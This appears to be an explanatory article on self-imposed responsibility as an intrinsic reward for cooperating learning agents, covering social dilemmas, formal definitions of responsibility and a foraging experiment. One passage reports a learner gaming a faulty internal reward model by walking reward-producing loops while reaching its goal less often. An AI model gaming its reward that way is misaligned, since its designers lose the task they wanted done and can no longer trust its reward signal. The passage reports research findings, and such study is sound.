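# Self-imposed responsibility as an intrinsic reward for agents learning to cooperate

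## Background: learning agents, social dilemmas and rewards from within

Self-imposed responsibility is the proposal that an artificial learning agent should subtract something from its own reward when it fails to help another agent that it could easily have helped, even though no rule requires it to help and no other agent will punish it. Collins, Houghton and Ajmeri (2024) introduced the idea in a workshop paper, *Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation through Implicit Responsibility*, where they call this duty an implicit responsibility. In the small simulated world they built, a forager with food to spare may pass another that is starving and has no energy left to look for food. A single berry would let the starving forager recover, and the giver would lose little by handing one over. If the passer-by walks on, it reduces its own reward.

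How an agent learns affects both why it would walk on and what it could mean for a program to take on a duty.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent starts in some state, which for the forager covers its position, its energy, what it carries and where the berries are. It picks an action, such as a step to the left, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard formal version, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′|s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov"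 means that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next, however the agent got there.

The agent tries to maximise its expected discounted return, which is the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, a berry eaten ten steps from now counts for about 0.90 of a berry eaten now, and one eaten a hundred steps from now for about 0.37. This discounting weakens the incentive to help, because the giver loses its berry at once, while any benefit from having kept a companion alive comes later, if at all.

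One common learning method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step the agent corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available to the agent in the new state. The reward r is a single number, so a reward for eating a berry and a penalty for neglecting a neighbour enter the update the same way. Adding a term to r can therefore change what the agent learns to do.

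When several agents share an environment, the Markov decision process becomes a Markov game. All agents act at once, their joint action changes the state of the environment, and each agent has its own reward function. Du and colleagues distinguish between games in which all agents receive a common reward, purely competitive games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and mixed-motive games in which individual interests partly agree and partly conflict. Foragers who each eat their own berries are in a mixed-motive game. The simplest way to train them is independent learning, in which each agent runs its own algorithm on its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment.

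### Social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. The two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma, and *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) uses a form of it that fits the foragers well. A player who cooperates gives the other a benefit b at a cost c to itself, with b larger than c. Suppose a gift of food costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the receiver. Each cell of the table gives the first forager's payoff, then the second's.

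| | Second shares | Second keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **First shares** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **First keeps** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each forager is better off by 1 if it keeps its food, whatever the other does, so two self-interested foragers end up with nothing when they could have had 2 each. A single meeting between a fed forager and a starving one covers only half of this table, because only one of them has food to give. It becomes a dilemma once either of them might be the one starving next time.

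When the game is repeated, cooperating can benefit the learner because the partner can cooperate in return. Wolfe and Plotkin work out when this is enough to move a selfish learner towards cooperation, if it keeps adjusting its strategy in the direction that most improves its payoff. Let ρ be the probability that the partner cooperates after the learner has cooperated, minus the probability that it does so after the learner has defected. One more act of cooperation takes c from the learner's payoff and adds ρb on average, so the learner moves towards cooperation only when ρ exceeds c/b, which is one third in the table above. If the partner's behaviour does not depend on what the learner did, ρ is zero and every adjustment moves the learner towards keeping the food.

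A repeated game has many equilibria (combinations of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone). Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, point out that agents that each optimise their own reward frequently settle in a poor one, such as mutual defection. Standard algorithms also assume a fixed environment, but each agent's environment changes as the others learn.

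The same failure appears in longer games, where cooperating takes many small actions instead of one choice. In Clean Up, a widely used test, five agents collect apples from an orchard. The apples grow only if some agent leaves to clean a distant river, which earns no reward. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained agents on their own rewards alone, and the group's total reward in this game fell to zero. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) still starts from the failure of independent learners in such games.

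Selfish learners tend to end up defecting, but not always. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated a population of 2,500 selfish learners playing the repeated dilemma. When all of them learned at the same rate, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied, it ended close to a strategy that always returns cooperation and forgives some defections, because the slow learners were still reciprocating when the population's course was settled. Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation from self-interested agents by having each play half its games against another learner and half against opponents with randomly drawn fixed strategies. An agent trained this way has to work out during play whom it is facing and adapt. Because adaptable agents can influence each other's behaviour, each pushed the other towards cooperating. When the researchers removed the varied opponents, or told the agents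 whom they were facing, the agents fell back into mutual defection.

Both results need partners who meet repeatedly and respond to each other. A forager that will die in a few steps unless another agent feeds it is unlikely to be able to reciprocate or retaliate. A reward based on the neglect itself would not depend on the forager doing either.

### Rewards from within

Researchers call the reward that the environment or the task supplies the extrinsic reward. An intrinsic reward is a further term that the agent computes and adds:

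total reward = extrinsic reward + weight × intrinsic term

The learning algorithm then runs on the total as it would on any other reward. Suppose each forager in the table subtracts w from its own reward whenever it keeps its food. Keeping now gives a reward of 3 − w against a partner who shares and −w against one who doesn't, while sharing still gives 2 and −1. Sharing lowers a forager's reward from the environment by 1, so when w is greater than 1, sharing is the better choice whatever the partner does. The environment's rewards are unchanged, but the agents are now learning in a different game, which is no longer a dilemma.

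The intrinsic term can represent very different motives. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), it is mainly a dislike of having a worse reputation than one's peers. Other work on Clean Up has used inequity aversion (a dislike of unequal payoffs) or a taste for influencing what others do. According to Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, "intrinsic motivation" in reinforcement learning normally means any interpretable term added to the reward, often chosen by hand. All of these terms are mathematically equivalent to reward shaping, the general practice of adding terms to a reward to steer learning. The difference is that the modeller interprets an intrinsic term as a mechanism inside the agent rather than something out in the world.

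The word "shaping" can cause confusion because it has a broad and a narrow sense. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish intrinsic rewards from shaping rewards, but they use "shaping" in the narrow sense of potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged. The penalty w in the example changes which policy is best, so it is shaping only in the broad sense.

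### What "self-imposed" can mean

If an intrinsic term is just a number that somebody adds to the reward, what makes a responsibility built from it self-imposed? Collins, Houghton and Ajmeri give the example of a person who finds a stunned pigeon and feels bound to move it somewhere safe, though nobody expects this of her. They contrast this with explicit responsibility, which comes from a rule, a promise or an assigned role. In their experiment, however, they themselves wrote the rules that decide when a forager is responsible for its neighbour, and they concede that these amount to an "idealised and thus explicit model". Collins (2025), in *Human Influences on Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, describes the agents as penalising themselves, by analogy with guilt or regret, and repeats that the rules are specific to one environment.

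Where the penalty is computed is also less clear than "self" suggests. The algorithm in the 2024 paper loops over every pair of agents, reads the full state of the world and deducts the penalty from the reward of an agent that neglected its neighbour. The agents learn the same thing whether we call this procedure part of each agent or part of the training program. Singh and colleagues point out that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, those for food as much as those for play, so location cannot separate intrinsic from extrinsic reward. They instead place rewards on a continuum, where a reward is more intrinsic the more distant its link to whatever ultimately counts as success.

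Mohamed and colleagues give an example of a more fully internal computation. Each of their agents observes what the others do but not their rewards. It learns a model of its own reward and applies that model to another agent's situation to estimate how well the other is doing. A social term based on these estimates produced cooperation in three games, and in two of them the best such agents matched agents that could read the true rewards. The whole computation happens within the agent, although the researchers chose the social term.

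So an agent can compute a reward term that it did not choose, and if "self-imposed" strictly means that the agent chose the duty itself, none of these agents qualifies. A weaker reading fits the foragers better. No other agent demands or rewards their help, and it does not depend on anyone watching. Some intrinsic terms fail that last condition. The reputation-seeking agents of Hughes and colleagues also compute their own penalty, but their cooperation in Clean Up collapses when players are anonymous, as it does in groups of human players.

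### Written, evolved or learned

A designer can search for a reward instead of writing it by hand, by fixing a measure of success and finding the reward that makes a learning agent score highest on it. Singh and colleagues tried this on a foraging problem they designed, in which a simulated bird looks for worms that appear at random at the ends of three corridors. The bird cannot see a worm until it stands on it. Success was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. A bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate about one worm on average, while a bird that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward the search found gave a small weight to eating (0.147) and a large one to actions the bird had not tried recently (0.989), and with it the bird ate about 409. Rewarding something other than the goal can therefore serve the goal far better than rewarding the goal alone, at least when the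 learner is as limited as this one. This gives some support to rewarding help when the aim is survival, though the experiment had only one agent and so did not test helping.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to social dilemmas. Their intrinsic term is the output of a tiny neural network whose inputs are the players' recent rewards. The agents learn their policies quickly under a given network, while the network's settings evolve slowly across a population of 50 agents, five of whom play in each game. When each agent had its own network, judged by that agent's own return, and players were matched at random, the networks made no difference in Clean Up and a moderate difference in Harvest, where greedy picking destroys the apple supply. Networks selected this way tend to evolve to favor selfish behavior. When all five players in a game shared one network, judged by the group's total return,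 they did as well as agents with hand-designed inequity aversion. Agents with individual networks also did well when cooperators played mostly with cooperators.

In Clean Up and Harvest, the intrinsic reward term evolved, so the researchers did not have to write it. They still had to choose the group's return as the basis for selection, and that choice produced cooperation under random matching. Every agent also had perfect knowledge of the others' rewards, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is not typical of real systems.

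More recently, researchers have used language models to write reward terms. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) have a model produce reward programs for cooperating agents. *GARDEN* (2026) describes a model that develops a single reward program for a family of related tasks. In this approach, neither a person nor the agent being trained writes the reward term.

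The agent has a larger part in the matter when it learns the term from the way others treat it. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), *Value Internalization*, a caregiver rewards a learner during an early phase and then leaves. While the caregiver is present, the learner trains an internal model to predict these social rewards, and afterwards the model supplies them in the caregiver's place. The learner's utility is

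U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the extrinsic reward, Rₛ the caregiver's, Rᵢ the internal model's prediction, and P is 1 while the caregiver is there and 0 afterwards. One of their tests comes close to the opening scene. A boulder blocks another player's way to its goal, only the learner can move it, and the caregiver rewards the learner when the other player arrives. Once the caregiver had gone, learners without an internal model soon stopped helping. Learners with one went on clearing the path, in layouts they had not met before, with nobody left to reward them.

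This case is the closest of these to what people ordinarily mean by a conscience, and it can go wrong in a way that a hand-written rule cannot. In a simpler task, where the learner itself had to reach a goal, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the learner's internal reward rose while it reached the goal less and less often, because it had found loops to walk in that produced high rewards from the faulty model. The caregiver's choice of what to reward also matters. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner expect that if the caregiver praised the learner as soon as it moved the boulder, when its part is done, a simple learner would conclude that moving boulders was the point. Whoever supplies the reward term, by whatever method, has to decide exactly what the agent is responsible for.

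## The conditions under which an agent counts as responsible

Collins and colleagues start from a general definition of responsibility as an expectation that an agent, or a group of agents, will bring about some future state of the environment, written φ. Most earlier work on multi-agent systems places the source of that expectation outside the agent. Responsibility then takes the form "A is responsible for φ under z", where z can be a law, an assigned task, a social norm or an agreement. In their example, Alice adopts a puppy in the UK. She knows that the law makes her accountable for its welfare and that her friends would disapprove if she neglected it, so z is easy to identify.

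Implicit responsibility has no z. The agent takes it on voluntarily, "without any explicit mandate, commitment or expectation". The general definition makes responsibility a kind of expectation, so the two are consistent only if the remaining expectation is the agent's own. Collins and colleagues suggest that implicit responsibility works through feeling in people, who may feel bad after failing to help and be more likely to help next time. In their learning agents, the responsibility penalty takes the place of that feeling.

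*Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) sorts existing notions of responsibility by what each requires. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it could have avoided it, and blameworthy if it also knew enough to do so. It is accountable if, in addition, avoiding the outcome was its task. It is sanctionable if it is blameworthy for violating a norm. A self-driving car that hits another at a junction is responsible for the crash if it could have stopped, but it may not be blameworthy if it could not judge the other car's speed. A car that misses a delivery deadline it could have met is accountable because someone assigned it the delivery.

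Collins and colleagues treat this literature as about explicit responsibility. The label fits accountability and sanctionability, where the task or the norm is the z. It also fits *Prospective Responsibility for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), which builds responsibilities from tasks to complete, properties to maintain and smaller nested responsibilities. It fits blameworthiness less well, because an agent can have the ability to prevent something, and know it, without anyone having issued a rule. Ability and knowledge are also two of the three conditions that Collins and colleagues set for implicit responsibility, so their test is less new than the distinction suggests. Their contribution is to have the agent apply the test to itself and include the result in its own reward.

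### Need, ability and awareness

Let φ be the set of states in which agent C can pursue its goals without help. Agent A has an implicit responsibility to bring about φ at a given moment if the state of the environment meets three conditions:

1. **Existence of dependency.** C's ability to achieve its goals is contingent on A's actions or resources.
2. **Capability to influence.** A can meet C's needs and bring about φ through its own actions or resources.
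3. **Awareness, or capability of perception.** A perceives the first two conditions, or could perceive them, even if C does not communicate them.

The wording "could perceive" makes the third condition broad enough that an agent cannot escape responsibility by looking away. In the foraging experiment, every agent sees the whole world, so this condition always holds and the experiment does not test it.

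Collins later describes the idea as helping when the personal cost and risk are minimal, but a small cost to the helper is not one of the listed conditions. Cost becomes a factor only when Collins and colleagues turn the second condition into code. A forager counts as capable of helping if, after giving a berry away, it would still have more energy than it needs to reach the nearest berry. For example, a forager with one unit of energy and two stored berries worth two units each would have three units left after giving one berry away. It is therefore responsible if the nearest berry is two steps away, but not if that berry is four steps away.

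This rule is meant to keep the helper from starving. It does not compare the helper's loss with the other agent's gain, and a forager that would be left with barely enough to reach its next meal is as responsible as one with ten berries in store. Collins and colleagues also say they consider only responsibilities that benefit both sides, not altruism. Their example of the stunned pigeon falls outside that limit because the pigeon is unlikely to return the favour.

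An implicit responsibility lasts until one of the conditions stops holding. At that point the agent has satisfied it if C has reached φ and violated it otherwise. The responsibility therefore starts as a duty about the future and becomes a judgement about the past when it ends. Researchers in game theory and logic have worked out both senses of responsibility much more precisely.

### Who could have opened the door

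Suppose robot C is stuck behind a door. Robots A and B stand outside, each next to a button, and either button opens the door. A and B each decide whether to press without seeing what the other does. Neither presses, and C stays inside.

The three conditions can be read in two ways when robots A and B could each open the door to let C out. If "contingent on A" means that C cannot get out unless A acts, then A does not meet the first condition, because B could have opened the door. B does not meet it for the same reason, so neither robot is responsible. But Collins and colleagues also say the conditions cover cases where the agent in need cannot recover by its own actions or through the natural course of the environment. On that reading, both robots are responsible. Their code follows this reading, since its test for dependency uses only the energy, berries and health of the forager in need.

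In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) define responsibility for games drawn as trees, in which each branch is an action and each path from the root to a leaf is one way the game can go. Let E be the bad outcome, which here is that C is still inside at the end. A group of players is forward responsible for E if it has a joint strategy that prevents E whatever everyone else does, and no smaller group within it has such a strategy. A and B can each prevent E by pressing, so each is forward responsible on its own before anyone has moved.

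Forward responsibility in this sense is a power, although elsewhere the term often means a duty. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023), for example, describes it as an obligation to bring about or prevent some state of affairs. Implicit responsibility turns this power into a duty by adding the conditions of need and awareness.

Backward responsibility applies to a path that has already ended in E. Baier and colleagues define two versions, and in both the responsible group must again be as small as possible. A group is causally backward responsible if it could have avoided E by changing its own strategy while everyone else kept theirs. It is strategically backward responsible if, at some point on the path, it could have ensured that E was avoided, given what it knew at the time. If no player forgets what it has seen and done, a group is forward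 responsible exactly when it contains a strategically backward responsible group for every path that ends in E, and no smaller group does.

A and B are responsible in both backward senses when each has one working button. The two senses differ when one robot knows more. Suppose each robot has two buttons, only one of which opens the door, and time for a single press, but only A knows which button works. B might have pressed the right one by luck, so both robots are causally responsible. Only A could have guaranteed that the door opened, so only A is strategically responsible. Under the scheme of Yazdanpanah and colleagues, likewise, both robots are responsible but only A is blameworthy. If both robots know which button works but only B has the job of minding the door, then only B is accountable.

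Baier and colleagues divide responsibility among several players using the Shapley value, a standard method for sharing out a joint result. If players join a group one at a time, a player's share is the fraction of possible orders in which that player's arrival completes a responsible group. A and B get one half each.

In a harder case from their paper, four bystanders arrive one after another at an accident with three victims, and each can save one victim. If the first and third help and the others do not, the fourth has all the strategic responsibility for the death that follows, because only the fourth could be certain that helping would save the last victim. An agent's share of causal responsibility can also depend on how others would have reacted to an action it never took. If only the first helps, and none of the other three would have helped whatever happened, those three share the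 causal responsibility equally. But if the fourth would have helped had the third done so, the third's share rises to two thirds and the second and fourth have one sixth each.

Parker and colleagues distinguish three kinds of backward responsibility:

- An agent is *actively* responsible for an outcome if its own actions guaranteed it, whatever the others did.
- It is *passively* responsible if, with the others' actions held fixed, it could have prevented the outcome.
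- It is *contributively* responsible if it belongs to some group whose actions guaranteed the outcome, and the actions of the rest of that group would not have guaranteed it.

No agent is responsible in any of these ways for something that was bound to happen. Contributive responsibility covers cases such as three men pushing a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. No single man's pushing guaranteed the fall, and no single man could have prevented it by stopping, but it seems wrong to say that none of them was responsible. Parker and colleagues prove that whenever an avoidable outcome occurs, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it.

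The table shows how the definitions apply to the two robots when neither presses. In the last column, the door opens only if both press.

| Definition | Either button opens the door | It takes both buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit responsibility, strict dependency | Neither | Neither |
| Implicit responsibility, loose dependency | Both | Neither |
| Active | Neither | Both |
| Passive | Both | Neither |
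| Contributive | Both | Both |
| Forward | Each alone | Only as a pair |
| Backward, strategic or causal | Each alone | Only as a pair |
| Shapley share | ½ each | ½ each |

Passive responsibility is the closest of these to the ordinary idea that an agent could have helped and did not. It works well when either robot can open the door alone. When the door requires both robots, one robot pressing alone would have changed nothing, so neither is passively responsible, and a penalty based on this definition would give them no reason to press. Contributive responsibility covers both kinds of door, but checking it afterwards means searching through the possible groups of agents, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of agents.

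### Predicting responsibility before acting

Active responsibility depends only on the agent's own actions. The other backward definitions also depend on the other agents' actions, which an agent doesn't yet know when it chooses its own. Parker and colleagues therefore define anticipated responsibility. An agent anticipates responsibility for an outcome under a plan if it would be responsible for that outcome in at least one combination of the other agents' possible actions and a starting state consistent with what it knows.

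Walking away from the door carries anticipated passive responsibility in both versions of the example. If either button is enough, A would be passively responsible if B also walked away. If both buttons are needed, A would be passively responsible if B pressed. Pressing never carries this risk. If either button is enough, A's press lets C out, and if both are needed, A's press can't be the reason C is still inside. Two robots that avoid anticipated passive responsibility will therefore both press, and C gets out in either version.

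This is an instance of a general result proved by Parker and colleagues. If a goal is possible at the start and every agent follows a plan under which it does not anticipate passive responsibility for missing that goal, the group reaches it. The result holds even when the agents do not communicate and no single agent could guarantee the goal.

The theorem is useful only when such plans exist. Suppose each robot has a red button and a blue one, and the door opens only if both press the same colour. Whichever colour A presses, B might press the other, and A would then be passively responsible for not matching B's choice. Every plan carries this risk, so trying to avoid responsibility doesn't help the robots choose a colour.

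*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) extends the approach to agents with several values, so it can include what an agent gives up by helping. In a variant of the earlier example with the door that either button opens, A is carrying a parcel and will deliver it late if it stops to press, but getting C out has priority over punctuality. Neither robot presses, so both are passively responsible.

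In the 2024 paper, however, an agent has an excuse if the others could have acted in a way that made its choice the better one. A has an excuse because, if B had pressed, A could have walked on, C would have been free, and the parcel would have been on time. B has no parcel, so pressing is never worse for B than not pressing and is sometimes better. B therefore has no excuse and is the only agent inexcusably responsible.

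A's excuse depends on whether B might have helped, not on how much A stood to lose. Even a one-second delay would excuse A if B might have helped, but an hour's delay would not if B were absent, because C's freedom has priority. If responsibility instead depended on A having little to lose, the size of the loss should matter and the presence of another possible helper perhaps should not.

Whether A helps depends on which kind of responsibility it tries to minimise. Parker and colleagues prove that minimising anticipated passive responsibility is the same as minimising worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between what the agent achieved and the best it could have achieved given what the others did. A presses because the worst it could then regret is a late parcel, whereas if it walks on, it could regret that C is still inside. Minimising inexcusable responsibility is less demanding because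 it rules out a choice only if some alternative would be at least as good in every case and better in some. A is therefore allowed to walk on, since that is the better choice if B presses.

### Weighing responsibility against reward

To serve as an intrinsic reward, responsibility must be a number that the agent can weigh against its other rewards. *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2025) computes joint strategies that balance each agent's share of expected causal responsibility against its reward. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) defines that share through counterfactuals, using a formula short enough to work out by hand for two agents.

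For any group S, let v(S) be the lowest probability of the bad outcome that the agents outside S could achieve if the members of S kept to their strategies. With two agents, A's share is

D(A) = ½ [v({A}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({A, B}) − v({B})]

where ∅ is the empty group. The example in the paper has two cars on a snowy road that may fail to stop when they brake, and its numbers carry over to a pair of unreliable buttons. Say that A's button works with probability 0.8 and B's with probability 0.4, and that one working button opens the door. Neither robot presses.

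- v({A, B}) = 1, since nobody presses.
- v({A}) = 0.6, the chance that B's button fails.
- v({B}) = 0.2, the chance that A's button fails.
- v(∅) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the chance that both fail.

So D(A) = ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the same calculation for B gives 0.24. A has the larger share because its button was more likely to work. The shares add up to 0.88 because C would have stayed inside 12% of the time even if both robots had pressed, and nobody is responsible for that 12%.

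If A presses and B does not, A's share is 0 and B's is 0.08. These shares depend on the robots' strategies, so they are the same whether or not A's button works. This is useful in a training signal because it avoids penalizing an agent for an attempt that failed by bad luck.

Mu and Najib then give each agent the utility

utility = expected payoff − λ × share of responsibility

where λ sets how heavily responsibility counts. This has the same form as an extrinsic reward with a weighted penalty, although Mu and Najib use it to find equilibria and do not train anything with it.

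In the example with reliable buttons, pressing could also reduce a robot's reward by c. If neither robot presses, each has a half share of the responsibility and loses λ/2, so a robot does better by pressing when the other won't, as long as c is less than λ/2. If the other robot does press, C gets out anyway and there is no responsibility to avoid, so the robot does better by not pressing. There are two equilibria in which exactly one robot presses, and a third in which each robot fails to press with probability 2c/λ. With c at 1 and λ at 10, that probability is 0.2, and C stays inside 4% of the time. The robots that avoided anticipated responsibility both pressed, which was safer for C but used one more press than necessary.

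The choice of measure also affects the size of the penalty. *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) compares three ways to measure active, passive and contributive responsibility. One uses the proportion of possible histories in which the relevant condition holds, another weights those histories by their probability, and the third is based on entropy. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose players cooperate three quarters of the time, the measures gave different results. None is obviously the right one to use as a reward, and agents trained on different measures could learn to behave differently.

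### What the definitions take for granted

All of these formal accounts assume a model of the game. The players in Baier and colleagues know the game, the other players and their own actions. The planners in Parker and colleagues' 2023 paper know what every agent is able to do, though they may be unsure of the starting state and of what the others intend. Judging passive responsibility after the fact also requires knowing the strategies the other agents were following. Parker and colleagues call this a very strong requirement in their 2024 paper, particularly when some of the agents are human. Anticipated responsibility can be judged without that knowledge, but only by considering everything the other agents could do.

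The calculations also take a lot of computing time. Baier and colleagues show that deciding whether a given group is responsible takes time polynomial in the size of the game tree, but the tree grows quickly with the number of steps. In Collins and colleagues' experiment, each forager has six actions, so two foragers have 36 joint actions at every step and about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible sequences after ten steps. Parker and colleagues work from a compact description of the game instead of the full tree, but checking passive responsibility is then NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in all cases.

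A Q-learning agent has almost none of the required knowledge. It has no model of how likely each action is to lead to each new state or of what the other agents will do, and it does not estimate how well C will fare. It also observes only the path it took, so a robot that walks past the button receives no data on what would have happened if it had pressed it. Mu and Najib leave the use of their shares in multi-agent reinforcement learning to future work.

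Collins and colleagues wrote the conditions as checks on the current state, using only energy, health, stored berries and distances. The checks need no game tree or knowledge of anyone's strategy, so a program can run them at every step of training. But they accept that agents in more complex environments would have to approximate such rules for themselves. Collins is investigating whether empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can influence future states, could replace these rules.

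## The self-penalty and the foraging experiment

Collins and colleagues tested their penalty on a four-by-four grid shared by two foragers. The grid holds one berry for each living forager. A forager picks up a berry by moving onto its cell, and a new berry then appears in a random free cell.

Each forager starts with 2 units of energy and 6 units of health, the maximum for each, and spends one unit of energy per step. When its energy reaches zero, it becomes helpless, meaning it cannot act and loses one unit of health per step. When its health reaches zero, it dies and the simulation removes it. Eating a berry restores both energy and health to the maximum. A forager can carry up to ten berries and automatically eats one when its energy runs out, so each stored berry provides energy for two more steps.

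At each step a forager can move in one of four directions, stay where it is, or throw. A throw passes one stored berry to the other forager at any distance, and a helpless forager that receives a berry eats it immediately. The giver loses the berry but spends no energy in that step.

The environment provides a reward of 0.1 for each berry collected and none for eating, giving or staying alive. A forager that gives away a berry therefore keeps the reward for collecting it, but loses two steps' worth of energy and the time it takes to throw.

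### Why sharing could pay

The experiment needs a world in which no forager can live for long on what it finds for itself. Collins and colleagues describe a threshold, E\*, for the energy a berry supplies. Below it, foragers that cannot throw will all eventually starve, even if they coordinate their foraging perfectly. They estimate E\* as the average distance from a forager to its closest berry over all possible placements.

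For two berries on a four-by-four grid, that average is about 1.97 steps, and a berry in the experiment supplies 2 units of energy. This estimate puts the world almost exactly at the threshold, although it was meant to be below it. The estimate is rough because two foragers are sometimes closest to the same berry, and one of them then has to walk further.

A forager is much worse off alone. After one forager dies, the simulation does not replace the next berry that the survivor collects, so only one berry remains on the grid. That berry is 2.67 steps away on average and gives the survivor only 2 units of energy. A selfish forager therefore has some reason to keep its neighbour alive even if the neighbour never helps in return, although a living neighbour also competes for berries.

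Sharing has another advantage because of how health works. A helpless forager uses no energy and can survive for nearly six steps on its health alone. A berry that arrives just in time refills both its health and its energy, so one gift can sustain it for almost eight steps. A forager living on its own store gets only two steps from each berry, because it eats as soon as its energy reaches zero, before it has lost any health. The best time to help is therefore often later than the first opportunity.

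Collins later wrote that, under some environment settings, strategic sharing leaves both the individual and the group better off than pure self-interest or pure altruism. Neither his paper nor the original gives survival times for foragers that follow such fixed strategies. The only published setting is the four-by-four world described here, and the size of sharing's advantage there is unknown.

### When a forager pays the penalty

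Since awareness is guaranteed in this world, the program checks only need and ability. Write e for a forager's energy, h for its health and b for the number of berries it carries. Forager j needs help if

eⱼ = 0, bⱼ = 0 and hⱼ > 0

After giving away one berry, forager i would have a spare energy of

ωᵢ = eᵢ + 2(bᵢ − 1)

The 2 is the energy in a berry. Forager i is able to help if kᵢ ≤ ωᵢ, where kᵢ is the number of steps to the nearest berry. This also rules out a forager with nothing to give, because its spare energy is at most zero and the nearest berry is at least one step away. (The main text of the paper requires k to be strictly less than ω, whereas the printed algorithm also accepts equality.)

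Forager i is responsible for j whenever both tests hold. After each step, the program compares the old state with the new one:

```
for each forager i:
    for each other forager j:
        if i was responsible for j in the old state
        and i is not responsible for j in the new state
        and j's health is below the maximum in the new state:
            subtract p from i's reward for this step
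```

The penalty in the experiment is 0.9, so one violation cancels the reward for nine berries. The paper's parameter list gives p as −0.9, which would turn the penalty into a bonus if the algorithm subtracted it literally. The text calls p a penalty throughout, so the minus sign is presumably a notation error.

A forager penalises itself once, when the responsibility ends with the neighbour still in trouble, rather than at each step on which it fails to help. Suppose forager i has 2 units of energy and two stored berries when j becomes helpless, and i ignores j and always finds its next berry two steps away.

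| Step | j's health | i's spare energy | Steps to nearest berry | Is i responsible? | i's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 | Yes | – |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Yes | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Yes | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| 6 | 0 (dead) | – | – | No | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |

Over these six steps, i collects three berries and ends with a total of −0.6. If it had thrown a berry at once and then foraged, it would have had time to collect two, for a total of 0.2, provided the revived neighbour stayed out of its way. Without the penalty, walking on would earn 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 for helping. An agent rewarded only for berries therefore has to learn the value of helping from what happens later, when a living neighbour keeps a second berry on the grid or throws one back.

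Because the penalty comes at the end, i can also wait before helping. It could collect two berries, throw one to j on the fifth step and incur no penalty. Waiting works well where later help does more good, but a forager that waits too long loses its neighbour.

An agent can also be penalized for a responsibility while the other agent is still alive. Suppose i has 2 units of energy and one stored berry, and is standing next to a berry while j is helpless. i's spare energy is 2, so it is responsible. It steps onto the berry, which raises its spare energy to 3, but the nearest berry is now four steps away. The program no longer counts i as able to help, and j is still helpless, so i loses 0.9 at once. But j may have several steps to live, and i is carrying two berries. If i throws one on the next step, j recovers, but the program does not reverse the penalty.

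In that case, the penalty depends on where a berry happened to appear. A forager can also incur the penalty by standing still, which uses up spare energy without bringing food any closer. Each step towards the nearest berry, by contrast, reduces both the forager's energy and its distance to the berry by one. The rule therefore doesn't distinguish between a forager that wastes its chance to help and one that is unlucky with the berries.

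### The learning update

Collins and colleagues trained both foragers with deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates Q(s, a) with a neural network. The foragers' world has roughly 17 million states when both are alive, so a learner would visit only a small fraction of these states in a million steps. A network can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones.

The reward for forager i at each step is

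rᵢ = 0.1 × (berries collected) − 0.9 × (responsibilities violated)

With two foragers, each count is either 0 or 1. The network then adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error

[rᵢ + γ max Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]²

Here Q⁻ is a second, slowly changing copy of the network, which keeps the training targets from changing as quickly as the network's latest estimates. The penalty is part of the reward for the step on which the responsibility ended, and over many updates its effect spreads back to the estimates for earlier steps on which the forager could have thrown a berry. The forager doesn't need to remember that it was responsible, because the program can work out every responsibility from the two successive states.

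Each forager learns independently. Its network has two fully connected layers, and the main training settings are as follows.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 |
| Past steps kept in memory for retraining | 10,000 |
| Steps sampled from memory per update | 64 |
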